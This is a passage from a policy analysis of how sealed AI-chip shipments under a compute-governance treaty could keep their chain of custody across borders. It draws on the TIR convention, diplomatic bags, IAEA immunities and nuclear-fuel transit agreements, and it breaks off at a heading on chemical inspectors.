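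Otherwise the operator has to suspend the TIR procedure for the flight. The procedure is also suspended in any country that has not joined the convention, and Article 5 gives no protection there. When the container re-enters a member's territory, customs accepts the carnet again if the seals are intact. Since 2004, officers may also accept the carnet when the seals are broken, under the procedure for accidents. That is sensible for ordinary freight, but it would let a chip shipment resume its journey after an unexplained gap in custody.

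Membership is the larger obstacle. The United Nations' official list of parties, *Customs Convention on the International Transport of Goods*, had 79 entries in 2026. Several of the main places where chips are made, assembled or transferred are not on it, and some of the parties hardly use the TIR system.

| Place | Party in 2026? | Signs of actual use |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | No | None |
| South Korea | Yes, acceded in 1982 | Not in UNECE's table of carnets supplied in 2007–2017 |
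| Mainland China | Yes, acceded in 2016 | Operations to and from China rose 145% between January 2024 and November 2025, according to IRU |
| Hong Kong | No, China excluded it | None |
| Singapore, Malaysia and Japan | No | None |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes, acceded in 2007 | Fourth-largest issuer of carnets in 2025, according to IRU |
| Netherlands | Yes, accepted in 1982 | 1,000 carnets supplied in 2017, down from 9,650 in 2012 |
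| Mexico | No | None |
| United States | Yes, acceded in 1981 | Not in UNECE's table of carnets supplied in 2007–2017 |

A shipment from Taiwan can't start under TIR, because the office of departure must be in a member's territory and Taiwan isn't a member. Mexico isn't a member either, so TIR can't cover the truck route from its server factories to the United States, which would otherwise be an obvious use for it.

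TIR is used most outside the main chip routes. IRU reports that ten countries from Türkiye to Pakistan and Central Asia account for more than 70 percent of all carnets. The Gulf is the most promising exception, because TIR volumes there have grown more than sevenfold in two years. A truck carrying servers from Dubai to a Saudi data centre could use TIR today, but the flight that brought them from Taiwan to Dubai could not.

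### How smugglers have abused TIR

Most of the frauds that UNECE describes exploit the trust that later customs offices place in the office of departure. In one scheme, a smuggler declares wallpaper but loads cigarettes. After customs seals the truck, the smuggler swaps the cigarettes for wallpaper en route, so the goods match the papers on arrival. In another, the smuggler forges the stamps and seals of the office of departure on a genuine carnet, and officers in the transit states rely on an inspection that never took place. Some operators have taken out carnets for journeys that never left the country, to obtain customs seals for use in fraud.

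The European Parliament held an inquiry into transit fraud in the 1990s, and in 1999 the TIR states restricted access to the system, citing organised crime. Operators now need sound finances and a clean customs record. A state can exclude an operator that commits a serious offence, and must notify the operator's home authorities within a week. By 2018 the international database listed more than 33,700 authorised operators. For a haulage company, losing access could cost far more than the HK$90,000 fine that a Hong Kong court imposed on the shipping line in the Terrex case.

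A chip smuggler could adapt either of the first two schemes. The smuggler could have replica servers sealed at departure under an accurate-looking manifest and send the real ones elsewhere. The replicas would pass every seal check on the way, so catching the swap requires inspectors at the loading dock. A forged seal would work until someone compared it with a reliable record of the original. To detect it, officers at a distant border need a quick way to confirm what the office of departure did, which a paper carnet does not provide.

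### The electronic version

Governments have been working on such a system, called eTIR, since 2003. It lets national customs services exchange transit data directly, so an officer can check an entry against information from the office that made it. Türkiye and Iran completed a successful pilot in 2017, and its legal framework, Annex 11 to the convention, came into force in 2021.

Adoption has been slow. UNECE's *Annotated Provisional Agenda for the eighty-eighth session* (2026) describes free, open-source software released in 2025 for countries that have not connected their own customs systems, and invites governments to speed up their work. In early 2026, IRU and UNECE asked the customs services of the Turkic states to finish the technical preparations "without delay".

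The first eTIR operations followed in several Central Asian countries. Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan completed their first two operations in May, one carrying vehicles and the other vehicle parts, according to IRU's *Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan complete first eTIR operations* (2026). In July, television and music equipment travelled more than 1,200 kilometres from Azerbaijan to Uzbekistan, crossing the Caspian Sea by ferry and passing through Turkmenistan. IRU's *eTIR bridges three countries and Caspian Sea in Middle Corridor trade boost* (2026) calls this pilot the first eTIR transport to connect three countries.

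A verification body should therefore not count on eTIR being available at the main chip hubs. The system's design is still useful, because customs could report an opening within minutes, while officers still had the crate in front of them. The verification body would need its own access, since eTIR connects customs services and the guarantee system.

### Common transit and high-security seals

The European Union and its neighbours have a second system, common transit, that does not require a road leg. Its members outside the EU include Norway, Switzerland, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and Ukraine, and the European Commission (2025) describes the addition of Moldova and Montenegro. Operators file one electronic declaration and provide a guarantee, and customs services share the data. For servers that fly to Frankfurt and continue to Norway, common transit would work better than TIR. But it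 is a regional system, it protects revenue as TIR does, and officers along the route can still inspect shipments.

Stronger seals would not remove that power either. TIR sets no technical standard for seals, but many shippers use ISO 17712, an international standard that grades mechanical container seals as indicative, security or high-security. A high-security seal must withstand a pull of at least 10 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of a one-tonne load. Such a seal makes a quick theft harder, but a customs officer with bolt cutters can still open the container in seconds. Strength also matters less to a verification body than whether its examiners can tell the original seal from a good copy.

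### What a chip agreement could borrow

Mutual recognition is the most useful part of TIR. Officers in dozens of countries, including some that are hostile to one another, accept seals they did not apply. A chip agreement could extend this to verification seals, so that damaging one without authority would be an offence in every participating state. TIR members would not have to amend the convention, because Article 49 lets them grant greater facilities by separate agreement as long as these don't impede TIR operations.

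The presumption against opening is also worth copying, but Article 5's wording is too loose for cargo that a single inspection can compromise. An agreement would need to define which cases are exceptional, provide for a witness, and cover licensing checks as well as customs checks.

The compulsory record may be the easiest provision for a transit state to accept, since it leaves the state's power to inspect unchanged. Officers would only have to make the record TIR already requires and send a copy to the verification body.

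Transit states accept TIR's limits on inspection partly because another customs service has checked the load and an association in their own country will pay if duties go unpaid. With AI chips, their main worry is more likely to be an unlicensed or falsely declared shipment than unpaid duties. The verification body could give them a certified list of the contents and advance notice of any licence, and the sending state could accept responsibility if the list proved false.

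## Could AI chips travel as a diplomatic bag?

Customs officers may open a TIR load if they have a good enough reason, but international law gives them no such discretion over diplomatic bags, the sealed packages that governments exchange with their embassies. Any container can be a diplomatic bag if the sending state marks and seals it properly, so a pallet of AI servers could physically travel as one. Whether this would be lawful depends on who sends the servers and what they are for.

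### What the Vienna conventions protect

The main rules are in Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* (1961). The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* (1961) lists 193 parties, which is almost every state. Under paragraph 3, the bag "shall not be opened or detained", with no exception for suspicion. Paragraph 4 requires visible external marks on the packages and limits their contents to "diplomatic documents or articles intended for official use".

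A diplomatic bag stays protected even if the sender breaks the rule on its contents. Denza (2021), in *Draft Articles on the Status of the Diplomatic Courier*, explains that the drafters put the ban on opening the bag before the rule on contents so that the ban would not seem to depend on what was inside. A sender who shipped commercial chips in a correctly marked crate would breach the convention, but officers who opened the crate would also breach it.

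The ban on detaining a diplomatic bag matters too. The International Law Commission, the UN body of lawyers that prepares treaties, warned in its *Draft articles on the Status of the Diplomatic Courier* (1989) that holding a bag could raise suspicions that it had been secretly examined. A verification body would have the same worry about a sealed crate of chips held overnight in a customs shed.

Article 40 also requires third states to give a bag in transit the same inviolability that the receiving state must give it, even if the bag is in their territory only because of *force majeure*, such as a storm that diverts an aircraft. A treaty covering only a few named transit hubs would not protect a chip shipment that landed somewhere else.

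A courier carrying an official document that gives the number of packages may travel with the bag. The courier is immune from arrest but needs a visa if the transit state requires one. The sender can also entrust the bag to the captain of a scheduled commercial flight, but the captain does not gain a courier's status.

Consular bags have weaker protection. Article 35 of the 1963 Vienna Convention on Consular Relations also bars officers from opening or detaining them. But if officers have "serious reason to believe" that a bag contains something other than official correspondence, documents or articles, they may ask a representative of the sending state to open it in front of them. If the sending state refuses, the bag goes back to its place of origin. This resembles a joint opening in that the sender never has to let officers open the bag alone, but nobody from a verification body attends.

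### Why the 1989 draft articles never became a treaty

Concerned about continuing violations, the UN General Assembly asked the International Law Commission in 1976 to study a protocol on couriers and bags. The Commission completed 32 draft articles in 1989. Article 28 would have exempted the diplomatic bag from examination "directly or through electronic or other technical devices". Officers could still check the outside to confirm that it was a diplomatic bag, and under the commentary they could use sniffer dogs if they suspected drugs. Some members wanted to apply the consular rule to every bag, but the Commission kept separate rules for diplomatic and consular bags, hoping that more states would accept the draft.

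Governments did not agree on the draft articles. According to Denza, Canada, France, West Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and the United States argued that the existing conventions already struck the right balance, and saw no reason to standardise rules that were deliberately different, since consular bags were likely to contain less sensitive material. The UN Audiovisual Library of International Law's *Draft Articles on the Status of the Diplomatic Courier* (2021) records three rounds of informal talks between 1990 and 1992, which failed to settle several articles, Article 28 in particular. In December 1995, 19 years after its request, the General Assembly only drew governments' attention to the draft.

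The legality of scanning diplomatic bags is still disputed. Denza thinks Article 28 correctly reflected what states did. Nelson (1988), in *"Opening" Pandora's Box*, also read the 1961 convention as ruling out scans, but recommended reconsidering the bag's status to curb abuse. The American government calls an X-ray the electronic equivalent of opening a bag, according to Just Security's *What's in a Bag?*, which argues that a superficial scan is lawful if it can't reveal confidential communications. It surveyed 55 countries and found that 28 do not scan diplomatic bags, 21 scan all of them and 6 have more flexible policies, which makes it hard to call state practice settled.

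Those figures concern unaccompanied bags entering a country. States more widely accept scans of departing bags, because of aviation security. A pallet that changes aircraft must depart again, so it could be scanned even at an airport that exempts incoming bags.

Scanning is less of a concern for chips than for diplomatic letters. Governments fear that a scanner could read documents or reveal how their cipher equipment works, but a scan of a crate of commercial servers exposes no correspondence. Parties to an AI agreement could therefore probably agree to scanning, the issue that divided the diplomats. Some countries in the survey don't scan a bag if the sender gives them a written list of its contents, and a verification body would already have such a list.

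### Three disputes over what counts as a bag

In July 1984 the Soviet Union claimed a whole lorry as a diplomatic bag. Swiss officials stopped it at Basel. According to Time's *Diplomacy*, they pointed out that although the convention sets no maximum size, a bag almost never included cartons of more than 450 pounds (about 200 kilograms). After much haggling, they let the lorry drive on to the Soviet mission in Geneva.

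West German officials then halted the lorry at the East German border. The Soviets agreed to an inspection at their embassy, but the officials did not open the 207 containers inside, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* (1984). After a ten-day standoff, police escorted the lorry to the border, though no one had independently checked the Soviet claim that it contained radio, electrical and other routine equipment.

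Size may not have been the problem. The nine tons were spread over 207 containers, an average of about 43 kilograms each, far below the Swiss figure. Some West European diplomats in Moscow thought the dispute was about documentation, according to The Press' *Truck reprisal feared* (1984). The Soviet Union itself accepted entire lorries as diplomatic bags and let Western missions bring in building materials that way. By the Swiss figure, an eight-chip server of about 130 kilograms would be acceptable, but a 72-chip rack, at well over a tonne, would not.

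West German officials inspected the load without opening any packages. A similar compromise for chips would leave the seals on individual crates intact, but it would not satisfy an officer who doubted what was in them.

Paperwork mattered even more in the Dikko case that same month. On 5 July, kidnappers seized Umaru Dikko, a former Nigerian minister living in London, and took him to Stansted airport in a crate. The Home Secretary told Parliament the next day that officers had opened two crates waiting for a Nigerian Airways cargo plane (Hansard, 1984). They found Dikko unconscious in one, beside a man with drugs and syringes, and two more men in the other.

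A customs officer had first telephoned the Foreign Office to ask whether the crates qualified as diplomatic bags, according to BBC's *The foiled Nigerian kidnap plot*. They did not, because they lacked the usual visible markings and no courier accompanied them with the required document. One member of parliament suggested that someone had marked them "diplomatic property". Even if so, the marking might not have exempted them from a search. The Christian Science Monitor's *Britain looks for ways to stop diplomatic violence* distinguishes a diplomatic bag, which is exempt from searches, from diplomatic baggage, which is exempt only in some circumstances.

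The Home Secretary did not answer directly when another member asked him to confirm that officers could never have opened the crates if the marks had been correct. Earlier that year, after someone in the Libyan mission in London shot a policewoman, the British government had treated the mission's bags as protected. Denza lists that case among those in which a bag carried weapons. Whether a shipment is protected can therefore depend on its labels, not on whether its contents are dangerous.

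Even a protected bag may be opened. In March 2000 Zimbabwe impounded a seven-tonne British shipment, and customs officers forced it open four days later. IRIN's *Southern Africa*, a UN humanitarian news bulletin, reports that they found equipment for protecting communications and tools to install it. Zimbabwe claimed a right to open unusually large diplomatic packages. The Irish Times' *Britain recalls its envoy in new dispute with Zimbabwe* reports that Zimbabwe's foreign minister said there were "reasonable grounds to be suspicious" because Britain had refused to declare the contents, which he said international law required it to do.

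Article 27 sets no size limit and does not require the contents to be declared. When Zimbabwe opened a British diplomatic shipment, Britain recalled its ambassador in protest, but that could not undo the opening. If the shipment had held chips, the damage would have been much the same as if no rule had existed. Zimbabwe could have followed the consular rule by asking a British representative to open the shipment and sending it home if Britain refused.

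### Ordinary cargo for an embassy

Addressing a crate to an embassy does not make it a diplomatic bag. Article 36 of the 1961 convention exempts articles for a mission's official use from customs duty, but not from inspection. It gives a diplomat's personal baggage more protection from inspection than it gives those articles.

| Consignment | May officers open it? | Who has a right to attend? |
|---|---|---|
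| Diplomatic bag | Not without the sending state's consent | The convention provides for no opening |
| Consular bag | No, but they may ask the sending state to open it or else take it back | A representative of the sending state opens it in front of officers |
| A diplomat's personal baggage | Yes, if they have serious grounds to suspect prohibited or non-exempt articles | The diplomat or an authorised representative |
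| Ordinary cargo addressed to an embassy | Yes, under national customs law | Nobody under the convention |

The US State Department's *Diplomatic Cargo Shipments And Inspections*, a notice dated 18 June 2004, told foreign missions that their cargo was "fully subject to inspection". Inspections of all kinds of shipments had increased since September 2001, and officers often chose shipments at random. The department's conversations with customs inspectors suggested that the most common reason for inspecting diplomatic cargo was that nobody had identified it as diplomatic. The notice gives no figures, so the effect of better labelling is unknown.

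The notice advises missions to clearly label the shipment as diplomatic on the bill of lading and to require the shipping company to tell them immediately if customs selects it for inspection. The mission can then ask the State Department to intervene, though the notice warns that this may not work. The mission also has to pay for moving the cargo to a scanner or for staff to open it.

A verification body could adopt both precautions without any special legal status. If a contract required it to be told when a shipment was selected for inspection, its inspector could have time to reach the port, but only if customs was willing to wait.

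### Would AI chips qualify?

A government has the strongest case for using the bag when it is sending its own computers. The International Law Commission's list of permitted contents includes coding and radio equipment, and Denza mentions bulky items such as photocopiers. The sending state's regulations define what is for official use. A government could reasonably send a server in the bag if it wanted to run an AI model inside its embassy so that confidential material never left the building.

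Size would not be an obstacle. The Commission considered a clause under which the sending and receiving states would agree on a maximum size or weight, but left it out of the draft. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2018), a modern American pouch often fills a whole shipping pallet. Three eight-chip servers weigh about 390 kilograms and could fit on one pallet.

Sending commercial chips in a diplomatic bag is much harder to justify. A server that a company will use to train models for its customers is not for a mission's official use, even if a government temporarily owns it. Denza adds that a state's regulations on the bag should take account of the other country's import and export laws. If Malaysia requires a permit to move advanced AI chips through the country, a closed bag would hide goods that its officers want to check.

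A diplomatic bag must also travel between a government and its missions, or between those missions, and a data centre is neither a government nor a mission. Most AI chips start their journey in Taiwan, which most governments do not recognise as a state, so few have an embassy there and many have unofficial offices instead. Taiwan may grant those offices privileges similar to an embassy's, but those privileges would not bind a transit state.

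A more basic problem is that the bag belongs to the sending state. The convention stops other governments from opening it, but the sending state can open, repack and reseal it whenever it likes. A verification body also needs protection against the sender, so it would still have to put its own seal on each crate. The sending state could also let another government open the bag without asking the inspectors, because it can waive the legal protection.

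Transit states would have good reason to object. They would have to let through a crate they could not open, relying on the assurances of a government they might not trust. The convention would not entitle them to a list of the contents. A certified packing list from the verification body would help, but it would also remove much of the secrecy that governments created the bag to protect.

A state could also use diplomatic bags to evade an AI agreement. One pallet-sized pouch could hold enough servers for a cluster that would need monitoring under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Moving a hundred servers, or about 13 tonnes, would be more conspicuous. The parties could agree to allow scans of one another's bags, which the Commission considered compatible with its own draft.

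Governments would also put their own correspondence at risk if they used bags for commercial chips. Higgins (1985), in *The Abuse of Diplomatic Privileges and Immunities*, observes that states generally comply with diplomatic law because the reciprocal benefits are visible. Almost every host government has its own embassies and bags to protect abroad. Article 47 of the 1961 convention lets a state retaliate by applying a rule restrictively to a government that has applied that rule restrictively to the state's own mission. If a transit state responded to chip shipments by reading the bag rules narrowly, the sending state could do the same in return, and both would lose some protection for their diplomats' papers.

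Retaliation was a concern in both 1984 disputes. Western diplomats in Moscow expected the Soviet Union to delay their supplies after West Germany stopped the lorry. The day after the discovery at Stansted, Nigeria was holding a British Caledonian airliner with its crew and passengers. If a state opened a verification body's shipment, the body would have no embassies or bags of its own to use in retaliation, so it would depend on its member governments to respond in kind.

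### The bags of international organisations

Some international organisations can also send protected bags. The UN's 1946 convention on privileges and immunities lets it send and receive "its correspondence by courier or in bags", with the same protection as diplomatic couriers and bags. A 1947 convention gives similar rights to the UN's specialised agencies. In 1989, the International Law Commission prepared an optional protocol to extend its more detailed rules to organisations "of a universal character", a category that includes the UN, its specialised agencies and the IAEA. The protocol failed along with the rest of the draft.

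Calling a new verification body an international organisation would not give it these rights. The Coalition Technical Body that Scher and colleagues propose, for example, would start outside the UN system. Its founding treaty could grant it the right to use a diplomatic bag, but a transit state that had not joined the treaty would not have to honour that right. If the UN or one of its specialised agencies took on the verification work, it could use its existing rights in any state that had accepted the relevant convention.

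Even then, the bag would be a poor fit for the chips themselves, because a company's servers are neither the organisation's correspondence nor its property. Inspectorates have separate protections for equipment they own, but a container doesn't gain those protections just because it carries an inspectorate's seal.

An organisation's bag would be more useful for the verification body's records. Inspectors at the loading dock could use it to send their colleagues at the destination the list of chip identifiers and close-up photographs of each seal, without customs officers or the chips' owner seeing them. A smuggler who obtained those photographs could more easily make a convincing copy of the seal. Unused seals need the same secrecy, but they are harder to describe as correspondence, so the founding treaty would have to explicitly cover them.

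## How do nuclear and chemical inspectorates move sealed items across borders?

States have agreed to protect property owned by international inspectorates, so inspectorates don't need to treat their equipment as diplomatic correspondence. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) routinely take seals, cameras and samples across borders, and chemical weapons inspectors travel with their own analytical instruments. Nuclear fuel has also crossed transit states in sealed railway wagons, under agreements that settle in advance who may approach the cargo. These arrangements are closer to what a verification body needs than customs seals or diplomatic bags are. But most of them cover an inspectorate's own property or a small number of escorted shipments, whereas AI chips are commercial goods that move in large volumes.

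### The IAEA's immunity from search

The IAEA's main protection is a 1959 treaty, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *Agreement on the Privileges and Immunities of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2019). Section 4 makes the agency's property immune from search, confiscation and "any other form of interference", including by administrative action. The immunity applies "wherever located and by whomsoever held", so it covers a crate of cameras in an airline's warehouse in a country where the agency has no work to do. Customs officers have no right to open the crate if they suspect its contents, although they would under the TIR Convention.

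Under Section 8, articles that the agency imports or exports for its official use are exempt from customs duties and from import and export bans. The section does not mention transit, so a state that licenses goods in transit could argue that its licensing rule still applies. However, impounding the crate for lack of a licence would look very much like interference under Section 4.

The definition of property may be the most useful part for AI chips, because it includes property "in the custody of the Agency" as well as what the agency owns. A verification body with the same clause might be able to protect a company's servers by taking custody of them for the journey, without buying them. It would probably have to control the crate and take responsibility for it, which it may not want to do for cargo worth millions of dollars.

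The agency also owns its seals. An officer who cuts one from a company's container arguably interferes with agency property, even if the container has no immunity. The customs service could reply that it was searching the container and had to cut the seal to open it. The 1959 agreement does not settle this argument.

### Which states have accepted it?

The IAEA's *Agreement on the Privileges and Immunities of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2025) lists 100 parties as of April 2025, out of about 180 member states. The parties include several important places on chip routes that have not joined TIR, such as Singapore, Japan and Mexico. China, South Korea and the Netherlands have also accepted the agreement. The United States, Malaysia, the United Arab Emirates, France, Israel and Qatar have not. Taiwan is not on the list.

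States outside the agreement still have some obligations. The IAEA's founding statute entitles the agency to whatever privileges it needs to do its work in each member state, though it leaves the details to separate agreements. A 1945 US law makes the property of designated international organisations immune from search, and President Eisenhower designated the IAEA in 1957. A verification body could ask for the same treatment from a government that didn't want to ratify another treaty, but a legislature can change a domestic law without consulting anyone abroad.

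The IAEA's list of reservations, *Agreement on the Privileges and Immunities of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, shows where parties have limited their acceptance of the agreement. Most reservations concern the tax and legal status of a state's own nationals, or reject the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, as China and Russia do. If either country opened an IAEA crate, the agency would have a good legal complaint but could not take it to the court without that government's consent.

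Two reservations go further. Chile reserves the right to expropriate agency property on grounds of public importance or national interest. Saudi Arabia, which joined in August 2024, limits the protection of the agency's sealed bags. If officials suspect that a bag contains something it shouldn't, they may ask for it to be opened in front of them and a representative the agency chooses. If the agency refuses, the bag is sent back. The reservation resembles the consular rule, except that the representative acts for the agency. The reservation is a recent example of what a cautious government will accept.

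### Equipment, samples and exports under safeguards

Most states also have a safeguards agreement, under which the IAEA checks that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The agency's standard text, from 1972, applies the 1959 agreement to states that have accepted it. Other states must grant enough privileges for the agency to work effectively, and their obligations may not be lighter than those of the parties to the 1959 agreement. This helps to cover Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates. However, the privileges are for the agency's work under each state's own safeguards agreement, so they less clearly protect a crate that changes planes in Dubai on its way to inspectors in a third country.

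Under the standard text, the agency can arrange to use its own measuring and surveillance equipment, apply seals, and ship samples. The inspected state has a practical role in these arrangements, because a sample of nuclear material may need export papers, approved packaging and a willing carrier. After removing one of the agency's traditional metal seals, inspectors take it back to headquarters in Vienna, where staff compare marks inside it with images made before use. The removed seal therefore still needs protection at the airport.

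The standard text also has rules for nuclear exports, which resemble the chip transfers in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. For larger transfers, the exporting state normally notifies the agency at least two weeks before the material is packed. Inspectors may then identify and measure the material and seal it for shipping. The receiving state also gives notice, so that inspectors can check the material when it is unpacked. The agency is not allowed to delay the transfer, whereas the draft treaty would make each chip transfer wait for approval.

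Transit states have almost no part in this system. Under the standard text, the exporting state is responsible for the material until responsibility passes to the receiving state. A state does not become responsible merely because the material crosses its territory. If an unusual incident, including a significant delay, suggests that material may have gone missing, the responsible state must send the agency a special report. A long customs hold could require such a report, but the exporting or receiving state would send it, and may not know what the customs officers did.

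A state may also distrust the equipment itself. In 2021, after an attack damaged IAEA cameras at a centrifuge workshop in Karaj, Iran said it was investigating whether the saboteurs had used the cameras. The agency agreed to let Iranian security and judicial officials examine a sample camera with IAEA inspectors present. This agreement let the agency install new cameras without giving Iran unsupervised access to them. Chinese officials who fear backdoors in imported AI chips might be offered a sample to examine in the same way, although a clean sample would not prove that the other chips were clean.

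There seem to be no published figures on how often customs services delay or open the IAEA's sealed equipment, either when it enters an inspected state or while it is in transit. The lack of public disputes is only weak evidence that officers comply, because the agency treats much of its safeguards work as confidential and has good reason to settle a problem at an airport quietly. The IAEA's experience therefore shows what states have promised, but it does not provide an opening rate for estimates about AI chips.

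### Uranium for the fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The IAEA has also arranged transit for large, valuable cargo of its own. It keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for member states that cannot buy reactor fuel elsewhere. Kazakhstan is landlocked, so a delivery from overseas has to cross another country. The agency signed transit agreements with Russia in 2015 and China in 2017.

The Chinese agreement has the clearest rule on seals. Article 2 of the *中华人民共和国政府和国际原子能机构关于经中华人民共和国领土过境运输往来于设在哈萨克斯坦共和国的国际原子能机构低浓铀银行的低浓铀的协定* (2021), published in Chinese by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, protects the uranium and its transport equipment from any interference during transit, and expressly counts removing the agency's seals as interference. It also exempts the uranium and equipment from duties, bans and restrictions in line with the 1959 agreement, which removes the doubt about whether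 that agreement's customs exemption covers transit.

China keeps considerable control in other ways. The shipper needs approval from the nuclear safety regulator and other authorities, which also supervise the journey, and the containers must meet Chinese standards. The China Atomic Energy Authority deals with these regulators on the IAEA's behalf and chooses the company that arranges the transit. The IAEA pays that company under a contract that fixes the timetable and the points where its responsibility begins and ends. Chinese officials therefore know what is in each cylinder and decide whether it travels and who handles it, which probably made it easier for China to promise not to touch the seals.

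The agreement has no procedure for a customs officer who suspects that the contents do not match the papers. It does not provide for a joint opening or a right to send the cargo back. Article 4 requires the transport to comply with Chinese law, which lets customs officers examine transit goods whenever they think it necessary. An officer could therefore cite Article 4, and the IAEA could cite the clause on seals. The clause on seals ought to prevail because it is more specific, but the agreement leaves disputes to consultation between the parties. China can also withdraw on two years' notice.

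Less detail is public about the agreement with Russia. The IAEA announced that Russia would ensure the safe and secure transit of uranium and equipment. *Agreement between the Government of the Russian Federation*, a short abstract from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), names the state nuclear company Rosatom as the responsible body and describes the agreement as open-ended. Neither the announcement nor the abstract mentions customs, but the IAEA's uranium should be immune from search in Russia because Russia accepted the 1959 agreement.

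Kazakhstan's agreement with the IAEA shows what a customs service might want in return for not searching a shipment. Under the agreement, reproduced in the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On the ratification of the Agreement between the Government of the Republic* (2016), officers may not search IAEA property, and the agency may put its own locks and seals on it. But the agency must send a list of the goods, in Russian and with their customs codes, at least 90 days before they cross the border, and give the means of transport and the border points at least 30 days before. Officials therefore learn far more about the cargo than they would from an ordinary declaration.

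The host agreement also allows some access without IAEA approval. Kazakh regulators may enter the store for safety and security inspections, the company running the site may enter to do its contracted work, and anyone the state sends may enter in an emergency. Kazakhstan must make sure that the operator records each such entry and reports it to the IAEA as soon as possible. The inspectorate is entitled to receive these records, unlike TIR's records of openings.

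After signing the transit agreement with Russia in June 2015, the IAEA still needed a contract with Tenex, a Rosatom subsidiary, which it signed in September 2018, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA and Russia agree on transit for LEU Bank*. The first 32 cylinders arrived from France through Russia in October 2019, more than four years after the transit agreement. Part of that time was spent building the store, which opened in 2017. Another 28 cylinders, from Kazakhstan's state uranium company, filled the bank in December 2019. Neither delivery seems to have used the Chinese route, so the clause on seals is probably untested.

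### Nuclear trains through Ukraine

Russia sent nuclear fuel by rail through Ukraine to reactors in Hungary, Slovakia and Bulgaria. The fuel moved under contracts between companies, as AI chips do, and no international organisation owned it, so in that respect it is a better comparison than the fuel bank. The three governments on each route signed an agreement about it. The University of Oregon has translations of the *Agreement between the Government of the Republic of Bulgaria*, signed in 2006, and the *Agreement between the Government of the Russian Federation, the Government of Hungary*, signed in 2012. Its *Agreement between the government of the Russian Federation* (2010) covers the route to Slovakia.

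For a shipment to Hungary under the 2012 agreement, the responsible authorities of the three countries would inform one another in writing at least 20 days before it starts and keep the details confidential. Russian guards would protect the train as far as one of two named railway stations in Ukraine, where the Ukrainian guards must be present at least an hour before it arrives.

The two sides then check the cargo's technical condition, radiation safety and integrity. Ukrainian border and customs officers also carry out their own controls. The guard commander lets them approach the train only with the knowledge and in the presence of the person responsible for accompanying the cargo.

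The accompanying person gives the incoming commander specimen impressions of the container wagons' seals to compare with the seals on the train. The two commanders and the accompanying person sign an inventory in three copies and keep one each. Responsibility for protection passes to Ukraine only after the border controls are complete and the guards have changed. At the Hungarian border, Ukrainian guards hand over the train in much the same way. If the commanders disagree, they draw up a written record and the accompanying person approves it.

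Customs officers keep all their ordinary powers under both agreements, which leave the movement of cargo across the border to national law and do not forbid officers to open a container. The agreements regulate only how officers reach the train and who must be present. This protection is much weaker than the IAEA's immunity, but requiring a witness may be enough to preserve continuity of knowledge if the witness can see everything the officers do. The transit state also gives up very little under such a rule, which may explain why Ukraine accepted it for three destinations.

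A verification body would have to change who acts as witness, because contracts between the sending and receiving companies settle the escort arrangements, and the accompanying person may work for one of them. With AI chips, a company could end up observing the inspection of its own shipment. Under the agreements, the incoming guard commander receives specimen impressions of the seals, and no one is required to show them to customs. This limits how many people could use the specimens to make a forgery, but customs officers without them could not tell whether a seal was genuine.

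Liability gives the guards a reason to examine the seals properly. If cargo goes missing, the party guarding it at the time is responsible or, if nobody was guarding it, the party on whose territory it was lost. If a Ukrainian commander signs for ten containers and the Hungarians find only nine, Ukraine cannot easily argue that the tenth never arrived. The commander therefore has to find any problem before signing, and an investigator knows which part of the route to examine.

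The rule covers only lost cargo. If an officer working alone opened a crate of AI servers and took nothing, nobody would be liable for the loss of continuity of knowledge. The three-copy inventory has the same limitation, because it can confirm the number of containers but not what happened inside them.

The Bulgarian agreement also covers transshipment, when cargo is easy to lose track of. The cargo travels by water between Bulgaria and Izmail, a Ukrainian port on the Danube, where workers transfer it to or from the railway. When it moves from ship to train, as spent fuel does on its way back to Russia, the Bulgarian and Ukrainian guard commanders both watch each container, and the Ukrainian guards take charge of it once it is in its wagon. Two observers could watch a pallet of chips change aircraft in the same way, but they would need access to the airport's secure area.

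An agreement like this can't keep a route open during a war. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the rail route became unusable for these deliveries, and by April Hungary was receiving Russian fuel by air over Belarus, Poland and Slovakia. Neither agreement provides for an alternative transit state. Chips are easier to reroute than nuclear fuel, but a verification body that had negotiated access at one airport might have to negotiate it again at another.

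### What happens when customs opens a radioactive package?

The IAEA's transport regulations, SSR-6, cover customs inspection of most radioactive cargo, which belongs to companies and hospitals. Officers may inspect a package's radioactive contents only where radiation exposure can be adequately controlled and qualified people are present. If customs orders a package opened, it must be "restored to its original condition" before going on to the recipient. The regulations are recommendations, but states adopt them in national law and in the international rules on dangerous goods. China's fuel bank agreement requires safety standards at least as high as those in SSR-6, and the Ukraine agreements cite an earlier edition.

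This rule exists to protect people from radiation, so the qualified person has to understand shielding but does not have to work for an inspectorate or record what the officers touch. Restoring a package makes it safe to carry again but does not restore continuity of knowledge.

The rule is still a useful precedent because it limits where officers open a package and who is present, without requiring them to trust the sender. AI servers don't emit dangerous radiation, but a careless officer could ruin $400,000 worth of equipment by exposing a circuit board to static electricity. Requiring a suitable room and a trained technician would therefore protect the equipment as well as serve arms control, and it would give the verification body's inspector some time to arrive.

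Ports, airlines and shipping companies sometimes refuse radioactive cargo even when it meets every safety requirement. The IAEA calls this denial of shipment, and customs rules cannot solve it. The refusals affect materials such as cobalt-60, which hospitals use in cancer treatment and manufacturers use to sterilise medical equipment. Common reasons include fear of radiation, the cost of training staff, and national rules that differ from port to port. Refusals have continued even though the agency set up an international committee on the problem in 2006 and another working group in the early 2020s.

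Carriers would have less reason to fear a crate of servers than a nuclear or chemical sample, and air freight for AI hardware is profitable. But each additional permit, inspection and threat of prosecution makes the cargo less attractive. Hong Kong's conviction of the shipping company and captain in the Terrex case showed that carriers can be liable for a customer's paperwork. If airlines at a hub decided that sealed chip shipments were too much trouble, a promise from the local customs service would not get the chips onto an aircraft. The verification body might therefore need contracts with carriers as well as agreements with states.

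### Chemical inspectors and their equipment

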